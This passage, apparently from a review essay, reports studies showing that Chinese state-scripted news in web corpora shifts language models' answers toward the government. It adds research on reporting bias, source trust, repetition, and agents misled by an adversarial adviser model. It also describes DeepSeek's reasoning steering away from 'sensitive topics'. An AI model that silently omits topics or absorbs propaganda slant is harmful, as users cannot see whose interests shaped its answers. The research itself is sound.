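The public corpus was CulturaX, whose developers built it from Common Crawl and removed duplicates. It contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. Waight and colleagues compared these with the state articles by counting the five-word sequences they shared. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their measure is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the web page × sequences in the article)

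They counted a page as a match if the similarity was at least 0.2. For example, an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share 120 sequences, which a single copied passage of 124 words would provide. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a third source, and the other judged that 95% did.

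About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. For pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese pages in the corpus. The lists of such sites were incomplete, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Still, the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages mixed official passages with other text, which may be why they weren't removed as duplicates. Waight and colleagues think that more of the matches come from standard official language spreading across the Chinese internet than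 from crawling newspapers that have to print the scripts.

A developer who blocked official websites would therefore exclude little of this material. The copying also removes the best clue to its source. A model can learn that party newspapers praise the government, but the same praise on a machinery company's website isn't labeled as coming from a party newspaper.

The corpus has about 41 times as many documents matching state text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

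State outlets have some advantages in getting their articles into a training corpus. They often publish without a paywall, while many independent news organisations charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. Censorship also removes criticism before a crawler can collect it. The match rate doesn't measure this effect, because no method can count pages that censors deleted or that people were too afraid to write.

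### Phrases that commercial models can finish

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state news in the models' output. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of the state articles and 1,000 distinctive of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters would have to change to make the two identical.

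The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed the general web phrases no more often. One model exactly completed a string of party slogans that included the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds".

A model could finish a slogan correctly just because few endings are possible. Waight and colleagues checked for this by searching 9.5 million web pages for the opening words of each phrase. Only 6% of the openings from state phrases always had the same ending, compared with 44% of those from general phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

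They also took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 widely reprinted articles. At least one of the five models could complete 37 of these passages. That is fewer than 1%, but a model is unlikely to complete a passage without having seen the article or a copy. Four of the models could complete the passage from a report of Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow.

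Memorisation is good evidence that a model was trained on a text, but it does not reliably indicate how much similar text was in the training data or establish any effect on the model's opinions. A model that can recite a party slogan may also be able to explain what critics think of it.

### Adding scripted news to a small model

The ideal test would be to train a large model twice, once with the state articles and once without them, but this would cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of added text:

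- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages, excluding any that resembled the state articles

They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version with no added Chinese text. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the answer from the version with added text about half the time.

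After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the model had trained on at most about 3.3 million tokens of scripted news, which is very little by pretraining standards.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general Chinese text. The figure of 80% overstates what scripting adds, because some of the shift comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Such text might be favourable because its writers are patriotic, because censors have removed criticism, or because official phrases have spread into it.

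The gap between scripted and unscripted news better measures the effect of scripting, though differences in subject could explain part of the gap. The matching used categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have mentioned national leaders more often.

The table summarises two of the answers after 64,000 examples.

| Text added | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
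|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted news | No, a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems, including possible government influence on results |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy | Yes, with strict oversight |

The answers follow the expected order on autocracy but not on elections, where general web text produced a more favourable answer than unscripted news did. That answer described a one-party state as having multi-party elections.

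A referee objected that commercial models are trained on state news mixed with neutral and critical text, whereas this model was trained on almost nothing else in Chinese. Waight and colleagues agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce how commercial models are trained. They also note that text used late in training tends to have more influence, and the state news came after everything else in their model's pretraining. The newer Llama 3.1 8B responded in much the same way, so the result does not depend on one model. The experiment is strong evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how large the change is in a commercial model.

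### The same question in Chinese and English

The added news affected the small model's answers most in Chinese and less in English. If commercial models learned from state news in a similar way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

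A second test used more questions and more models, with language models as judges. On questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The judges might have the same slant as the models they rated, but correcting their ratings with a sample of human ones made little difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

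These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, and a high percentage can result from small differences. If both answers criticised the government and the Chinese one was slightly milder every time, the score would be 100%.

Researchers' questions may differ from those that people ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. These prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team also used 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

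In WildChat, only about 1.7% of Chinese conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of 98 such conversations that the researchers classified, 46 began with a request for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and 29 with a request for information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot, through text that others wrote with one.

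The models in the original tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues provide a replication with newer ones on a companion website. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state phrases at much higher rates than the original ones. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that developers now use more state news.

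### Press freedom in 37 other countries

If state control of the press causes the difference, a similar difference should appear for other countries whose governments control the press. It should be easiest to detect where few people outside the country write in its language. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language.

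The less free a country's press, the more often models gave the more favourable answer in that country's own language. In the replication with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and this measure was −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were less favourable. Free newspapers often criticise their own governments, so independent journalism may contribute to the correlation, along with state control.

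The correlation could also have other causes. Much of the English text about a country like Turkmenistan probably comes from foreigners, who are likely to be more critical of repressive governments than of free ones. A model's English answers about repressive countries would then be unusually harsh, and its answers in the national language would seem favourable by comparison even if the local press were neutral.

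To check whether English was responsible, Waight and colleagues replaced it with Spanish and with Chinese. The Spanish comparison gave similar results, but it does little to answer this objection because Spanish-speaking journalists may be just as critical. The Chinese comparison is more informative because Chinese state media tend to defend authoritarian governments, which should have narrowed the gap. The pattern still persisted in three of the four models.

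Waight and colleagues also checked whether models are more positive about every government in certain languages. They asked about the United States and China in the same national languages and mostly did not find the same pattern, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. These checks make state control a more plausible cause, but only ten of the 37 countries are in the two least free categories, and those ten differ from the rest in much more than their press.

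### Training data or post-training

Developers can also change a model's political answers directly. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, distinguishes between bias caused by training data and bias caused by guardrails, the rules developers place on a model's responses. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Grok, Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rate six world leaders.

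DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other three did. Bias from the training data or from the guardrails could explain this, because a Chinese company chose both. But DeepSeek also rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it was more favourable to Xi in Chinese than in English. Training on a mixture of Western and Chinese text could produce those results, but a simple rule to praise Xi probably wouldn't.

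Other evidence suggests that guardrails also contributed to the bias. Before rating Xi, DeepSeek routinely wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its final answers did not mention them. The researchers could not determine how much each source contributed, and they call for new methods to separate their effects.

For the small Llama model, Waight and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. All versions of the model had the same post-training, so the differences between them must come from the added pretraining text. But scripted news made less difference to the answers when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training also influenced the size of the effect.

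The commercial models are harder to interpret. American companies have no obvious reason to train their models to praise the Chinese government in Chinese, so the praise probably comes from pretraining. The gap between languages could still depend on post-training. A company that does most of its post-training in English might make the English answers more critical and leave the Chinese ones closer to what the model learned in pretraining. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that some effects of post-training carry over between languages, which would limit this difference but might not remove it.

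Post-training can also hide a slant, because a model that avoids giving opinions may have learned from the same text as one that gives them freely. In the comparison of 37 countries, questions about named leaders produced much smaller differences than questions about institutions, especially in the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's general tendency to avoid judging political figures.

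Developers with a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, could test the explanation more directly. They could pretrain it with and without the documents that match state news, then compare the two versions before and after post-training.

### Believing the state or predicting the language

Commercial models answer the same question differently in Chinese and English. This looks more like predicting what people usually write in each language than holding one belief about China learned from scripted news, which should affect answers in every language. As Andreas's toy encyclopedia illustrated, a model can predict what a speaker will say without adopting the speaker's beliefs, and the language of a question is a strong clue to who is likely to be speaking.

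The experiment with the small model complicates this account, because scripted news in Chinese also affected its English answers. However, apart from Chinese, the effect was largest in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer. People who write in Japanese have no special reason to agree with the Chinese government, so the overlap in characters explains this pattern better than a general change in how the model represents China.

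To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask a model, in Chinese, how a foreign political scientist would describe China's elections. If it gave roughly the answer it normally gives in English, it would have learned both views, and the language of the question would only determine which one it gave by default. None of the six studies included this test.

The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, but not how accurate. The Misinformation Review audit gives some evidence that the two are connected. When GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek rated a leader more highly, they were also more likely to agree with false claims that flattered that leader. Nobody has tested whether a model that praises the Chinese government in Chinese also makes worse predictions about what that government will do.

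A person using the model may not care whether it believes its answer. Someone who asks in Chinese whether local elections are fair gets a neutral-sounding reply, with no sign that the Publicity Department wrote some of the text the model was trained on. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. A newspaper reader can ask who controls the paper and adjust for its interests, but the chatbot's user can't see whose interests to adjust for.

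### Health authorities and companies

A model is sometimes right to answer differently in different languages. A parent who asks in Korean when a child should have a vaccine probably wants the South Korean schedule. Waight and colleagues used vaccine schedules from 59 countries to test whether institutions other than state media affect models in the same way. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus how old a child should be for each dose, using each country's main language.

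The models gave the American answer most often, between 65% and 78% of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, so the informative cases are the 487 doses for which the official age was different. For these, GPT-4o was more likely to give the country's own recommendation if few people elsewhere spoke its language. The estimated probability was 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers and 16.8% for one with 98%. This fits the idea that health authorities have more influence where fewer outsiders write in the language. But the influence was weak, because even for a country with 98% of the speakers, the model usually did not give the official age.

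Waight and colleagues argue that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models too, but they did not test this. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mostly in one country.

A multinational company partly fits that description, because it repeats its approved phrases in many press releases. But journalists, regulators and dissatisfied customers usually write in the same language as the company, and it cannot censor them as a government can. A small company may have more influence over what a model learns about it, even in English, because its own staff may have written nearly everything about it.

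## Tests of whether models correct for slanted or incomplete text

Waight and colleagues showed that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but a model doesn't have to repeat the most common claims in its training text. It might infer an omitted fact from other passages, learn which sources tend to be wrong, or account for what a speaker stands to gain. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, with partly encouraging results.

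### The usual colour of a banana

Writers seldom state what their readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme studied this reporting bias in 2013 by counting phrases in large collections of text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the standard example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe". A program that estimated how often things happen from how often text mentions them would rank murder as more common than breathing.

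Colour is a convenient test because people can supply the right answers without consulting any text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with phrase counts from Google Books, where "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

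The bias was strongest for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach. A colour word preceded the names of these objects in an average of 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars. The colour mentioned most often in Google Books was correct for only 43.9% of the single-colour objects. The best language model that Paik and colleagues tested scored 42.9%, even though they counted its best result across several phrasings of the question. The models' colour judgements also matched the text more closely than they matched the human ratings.

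A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models. They gave each model a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and checked which of the 11 colours it gave the highest probability of coming next. The table gives their results for single-colour objects when the prompt began with five solved examples. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

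| Model | Size | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | about 0.35 billion | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | about 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Across all 521 objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and the human ratings also rose from 0.53 for the smallest version to 0.66 for the largest, while the correlation between its answers and the phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

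The phrase counts cover only colour words directly before an object's name. Liu and colleagues point out that longer passages, such as a gardening guide's explanation of how bananas ripen, may state the usual colour. The larger models may have been better at remembering such passages. They may also have learned that writers who mention a green banana seldom mean that most bananas are green. Either way, the information was in the text, and nobody had a reason to hide it.

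### Facts that more text does not supply

Size has helped less with other omissions. Kamath and colleagues studied models that learn from pictures and their captions. People who post a photograph of a match rarely write how many spectators are in it, what is missing from it or which object is to the left of another. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of about two billion captions from the web described spatial relations such as "to the left of".

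Researchers tested 32 versions of one kind of model, varying its size and the amount of training data. Increasing either one did not improve performance on spatial relations. At each of five sizes, the model chose the right description between 26% and 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

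People included more of the missing information when asked for it. When Kamath and colleagues gave people an older project's general instructions, 2 of 100 captions said what was absent from the picture or untrue of it, compared with 52 when they asked for such statements. In a separate test, further training on data with many examples of counting raised a model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

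Some commercial models did far better on spatial relations, with GPT-4o scoring 91.5% and a version of Gemini 98.5%. Their developers don't publish the training data, so the higher scores could have come from scale, specially collected data or both. The evidence that scale is insufficient therefore applies only to the models whose data researchers could examine.

Questions about conduct, such as whether a ministry will keep a promise, pose a further difficulty because usually every answer is possible and the model has to estimate which is likely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences. When one sentence described an impossible event, the models almost always gave the other a higher probability, as with "The laptop bought the teacher" and "The teacher bought the laptop". They were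 less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was more likely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

### Learning which source to trust

A model could cope with slanted text if it learned less from sources that had misled it before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with invented sources (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024). They took their main model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia already pretrained on the Pile, and trained it further in two stages.

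In the first stage, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training documents were definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" followed by "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings of letters that stood for two sources. The answers always fit the person named in a definition with the reliable tag and never fit the person named in one with the unreliable tag. For example, an unreliable definition might state that "abc" is Socrates while other documents placed "abc" in modern Britain.

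In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them. The researchers then asked about these new aliases, counting an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the person's name.

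This behaviour came from the first stage, where learning a definition with the reliable tag helped the model predict the answers in other documents, while learning one with the unreliable tag made those predictions worse. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the behaviour, since the model could predict the definitions equally well with either tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage changed how the model learns from each tag. Each training example pushes a model's parameters in a direction called a gradient. After the first stage, the gradient from a new definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradients from the matching answers, so learning the definition also moved the model towards those answers. The researchers don't know what produces this alignment and regard the explanation as incomplete. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets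 the result as a form of inference, in which the source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the other training data.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag's definitions were right half the time, the tag made no difference, and the gap between the tags widened as they became more informative. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, although it had seen answers that contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A source's good record can therefore lead a model to absorb its occasional falsehoods, even when the training text contains evidence against them.

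The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. The largest model in the study, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, also showed the effect, but it is small by current standards. All the data were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues call for a test on the kind of text that developers use. They could not explain why the model, when asked for names, did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

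Real documents rarely carry such clear labels. A passage of scripted news on a machinery company's website, for example, no longer has its source label, and a model can't apply what it has learned about a source unless it recognises that the text came from there.

### Errors that agree with one another

Even without source labels, a model might favour the truth because false statements tend to contradict one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marked which was which. Krestnikov measured the models' preference as

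correct share = probability of the correct solution ÷ total probability of the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8%, falling below 50% largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models did not favor the correct solutions in either case.

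One possible explanation for this is that a model has to memorise random errors one at a time but can learn a consistent false rule as easily as a true one. Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm that explanation, but neither did. Models did somewhat favour the truth over another false rule, which affected only the first step of a calculation. The results show that consistent falsehoods can survive training, but not that they always will. This weakens the hope that errors in a corpus will cancel out, because governments and companies try to keep their messages consistent.

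*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, with each table attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repetition can override these preferences.

The order reversed when a social media user's table appeared twice. Although the second copy added no evidence and named the same user, it moved the models' answers by about 30 percentage points on average. A single table naming two users who agreed moved them by only about 6 points, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Instructions to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. For one small model,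 further training combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect.

These tests put the text in the prompt, so they don't establish how repetition affects pretraining. They also covered neutral facts such as dates of birth, for which an official register is a sensible first choice. A model that ranks sources by type could still give too much weight to a government's statements on a subject where the government has something to hide. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources can outweigh the content and persist when models are prompted to avoid them.

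### Advisers with something to gain

Vigilance requires attention to motives as well as reputation. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three experiments, each closer to ordinary use than the last, to test whether language models pay attention to motives.

The first test was a game in which two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player had harder pictures, but could revise each estimate after seeing either deliberate advice from the first player or, secretly, the first player's own answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles. Like people, they moved their estimates further towards the secretly observed answers than towards the advice, so they treated what a player did as better evidence than what the player chose to say. They also moved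 their estimates further when the players would share a reward than when the players were competing.

The second experiment asked how much a recommendation should count. It used short written scenarios, or vignettes, about finance, property and medicine. In each, the person making the recommendation might be anyone from a stranger to a close companion, and might earn nothing or a large sum if the listener accepted it. Wu and colleagues compared the models' answers with a mathematical model of a rational listener, who assumes that the speaker values each outcome as

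joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete altruism. Suppose a bad product is worth −2 to the listener and earns the speaker a commission of 10 (all figures invented). A friend with λ = 0.9 values the sale at −0.8 and won't recommend the product. An acquaintance with λ = 0.5 values it at 4 and will. The friend would still recommend a product worth +2, so the friend's recommendation is informative and the acquaintance's is not.

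The researchers asked each model to rate the speaker's trustworthiness, the strength of the incentive and the quality of the product. They calculated how closely the quality ratings matched what the other two ratings implied. For the leading models without built-in reasoning, this correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91, and their judgements correlated even more strongly with people's, at 0.92 to 0.94. Among the reasoning models, the first correlation was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

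In the third experiment, the researchers took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the names of brands and products. They asked the model for the same three ratings, this time of the channel, the sponsorship deal and the product. In another version, they added a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The table gives the average correlation with the rational listener across the four ways of asking.

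| Model | Vignettes | Sponsored videos | Videos with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The models' ratings of a product were almost uncorrelated with their own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives. The added sentence raised the correlations, but they remained far below those in the vignettes. The models generally agreed more with the rational listener on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that other details distracted them.

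The correlations measure consistency, and a low one doesn't prove that a model was fooled. A transcript may describe what a product does, which a sensible reader would take into account but the rational listener in this test ignores. Wu and colleagues accept that the models' ratings may have reflected the speaker's competence. They had no independent measure of the products' quality, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings were too generous. Still, the contrast resembles the behavior of small investors, who could have known about stock analysts' incentives but traded on their ratings as if they didn't.

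### Agents that follow bad advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured the mistakes of six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, working as agents that choose actions to complete a task. The agents had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and offered suggestions. The researchers told it either to help or to mislead the agents.

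Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 70% of cases. Helpful advice raised their success rate by 20 percentage points on average, while misleading advice lowered it by 41. Agents that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The figures for individual models are imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites. However, misleading advice reduced every model's success on every kind of task.

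The agents could usually tell that the advice was bad, but they failed to use that judgement when choosing an action. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

The researchers tried two remedies. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 percentage points on average. A more elaborate procedure, which they call a vigilance harness, recovered 36. In this procedure, the model separately makes its own choice and rates the suggested action, without seeing the adviser's arguments. The harness then updates a trust score for the adviser and compares that score with the model's usual success rate.

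Both remedies lowered success when the adviser was helpful, the warning by about 16 points and the harness by about 17. The harness's formula helps explain its drop. Trust starts at 0.5, and helpful advice with the average rating of 0.54 raises it only to about 0.57. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would still overrule the adviser until it received more good suggestions or an exceptionally good one.

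### When no record contradicts the source

In these experiments, the models had some evidence besides the source's own statements. Other passages stated the colour of bananas, and questions and answers showed which tag was unreliable. The agents could inspect the code or the listing. In the vignettes, the models had no track record for the particular adviser, but their training text presumably included many accounts of friends, salespeople and commissions. A model can learn to discount a source only if other text or feedback shows when that source or similar ones were wrong.

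An action that nobody recorded leaves no such evidence. Suppose a ministry announces a bridge, then cancels it, and no document mentions the bridge again. The corpus would be the same if the ministry had built the bridge and nobody had written about it. Training on identical text can't teach a model to tell the two cases apart, however large the model is. The colour experiments give little reason to expect models to correct for unrecorded actions, because many people write about bananas and none of them benefits from concealing the fruit's colour.

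Partial records can be worse than none, because they can teach a model to trust the wrong source. In the earlier invented example, firms kept 92% of the pledges with a known outcome but only 54% of all their pledges. For a model trained on that text, a company pledge would resemble the reliable tag in Krasheninnikov's experiment. If the result carries over, the model would absorb new pledges more readily, and might give them more weight than true statements from a source with a worse record.

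A model could still discount a ministry's claims because it has read about other ministries that cancelled bridges. From those cases it could infer which way to adjust, but not how far. Large investors knew to treat a "buy" as roughly a "hold" because they could compare years of ratings with how the shares later performed. Without such outcomes, a model might discount too little or too much. Discounting too much also does harm, as it did for the agents that lost the benefit of good advice.

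The absence of a report is sometimes informative. If newspapers report almost every bridge opening, but none has reported the opening of a bridge that a ministry announced years ago, this suggests that the ministry never built it. A careful reader could infer this, as could a model that searched for the missing report. Pretraining doesn't prompt that search, because a model learns to predict documents that exist, and those documents don't show where a report is missing. Unrecorded actions may also leave indirect traces, such as a contractor's lay-offs or an unspent budget, though a model would have to connect them with the announcement.

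Feedback in post-training can fill the gap only if the people or programs giving it know what happened. A rater who has read the same press releases as the model will tend to approve its mistaken answers. Kamath and colleagues could ask people to write down what earlier captions left out because the pictures were still available. For a cancelled bridge, someone would have to visit the site or get the ministry's files.

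## How models predict people's choices and read their motives

Psychologists keep exact records of what people do in experiments, so researchers can ask a language model to predict participants' choices and compare its predictions with what they chose. They can also ask the model why a character in a story acted as he did and compare its answer with those of human readers. In several such comparisons, models predicted that participants would calculate more carefully and differ less from one another than they actually did. Models also judged a whistleblower's motives more kindly than human readers did.

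### Predicting choices between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 choices between two gambles. At least 15 people made each choice and received 10% of any winnings, so their decisions had small but real consequences.

One example in the study offers a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options are worth $5 on average. If the prize rises to $11, the gamble is worth 0.5 × $11 = $5.50. Someone who maximises expected value would then gamble, but a cautious person might still prefer the certain $5. If, hypothetically, 60% of people took the $5, a prediction that everyone gambles would be wrong about most people.

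The researchers described 9,831 of the problems to the models and asked which option a person would choose. The models sometimes answered immediately and sometimes reasoned step by step first.

| Prediction | Correlation with expected-value maximisation | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, after reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
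| GPT-4 Turbo, after reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, after reasoning | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would almost always maximise expected value, but real people did so much less reliably. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers had a different fault, and best fitted a theory of choice in which people are roughly rational most of the time but occasionally ignore the probabilities altogether.

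The prompt may have contributed to the result, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". But the prompt for immediate answers contained the same words, so this wording can't explain the whole effect. The reasoning models also gave a single answer to each problem, which can't represent a population that splits 60–40. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each option, its answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

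When GPT-4o was asked to predict what a monkey would choose, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what people had done, with a correlation of 0.63. Its predictions for men and women of various ages had correlations between 0.53 and 0.55.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that more recent reasoning models also follow expected value closely when they choose for themselves. In its fitted behavioural model, people were also close to risk-neutral on average, so the reasoning models seem to differ from people mainly in how consistently they pick the better option.

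A model's choices between lotteries may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers to survey questions about risk predicted how risky their advice on realistic dilemmas would be, but their lottery choices did not. A model gains or loses nothing in a lottery, so its choices lack the stakes that make people's choices informative about their preferences.

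### Inferring what somebody likes

Liu and colleagues then reversed the task, asking models to infer preferences from choices. They used an experiment by Jern and others (2017), in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet.

Psychologists usually model this inference in two steps. The first is an assumption about how people choose:

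probability of choosing a bag = e^(value of that bag) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all the bags

where e is about 2.718 and a bag's value is the total value of its sweets. People usually take the better bag under this rule, but not always. The second step applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whatever values would have made the observed choice more likely.

Suppose a black sweet is worth either 0 or 3 to someone, with equal probability, and every other sweet is worth 1 (all figures invented). If she takes a bag with one black sweet when it is the only bag on offer, an observer should still put the chance that she likes black sweets at 50%. If she takes it over a bag with one other sweet, the chance rises to 77%. If she takes it over a bag with four other sweets, the chance rises to 94%, because someone who places no value on black sweets would make that choice only 2% of the time.

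After reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the 47 choices almost exactly as people had, with a correlation of 0.97. Two versions of the rational account had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings. People therefore interpret others' choices as if others were rational, although their own choices between gambles often aren't. Liu and colleagues conclude that models resemble how people expect one another to behave more than how people actually behave.

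The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so they could not compare human predictions with the models'. They instead cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others are. The ranking task also has a sensible solution, so a model might match people on it because both solve it well.

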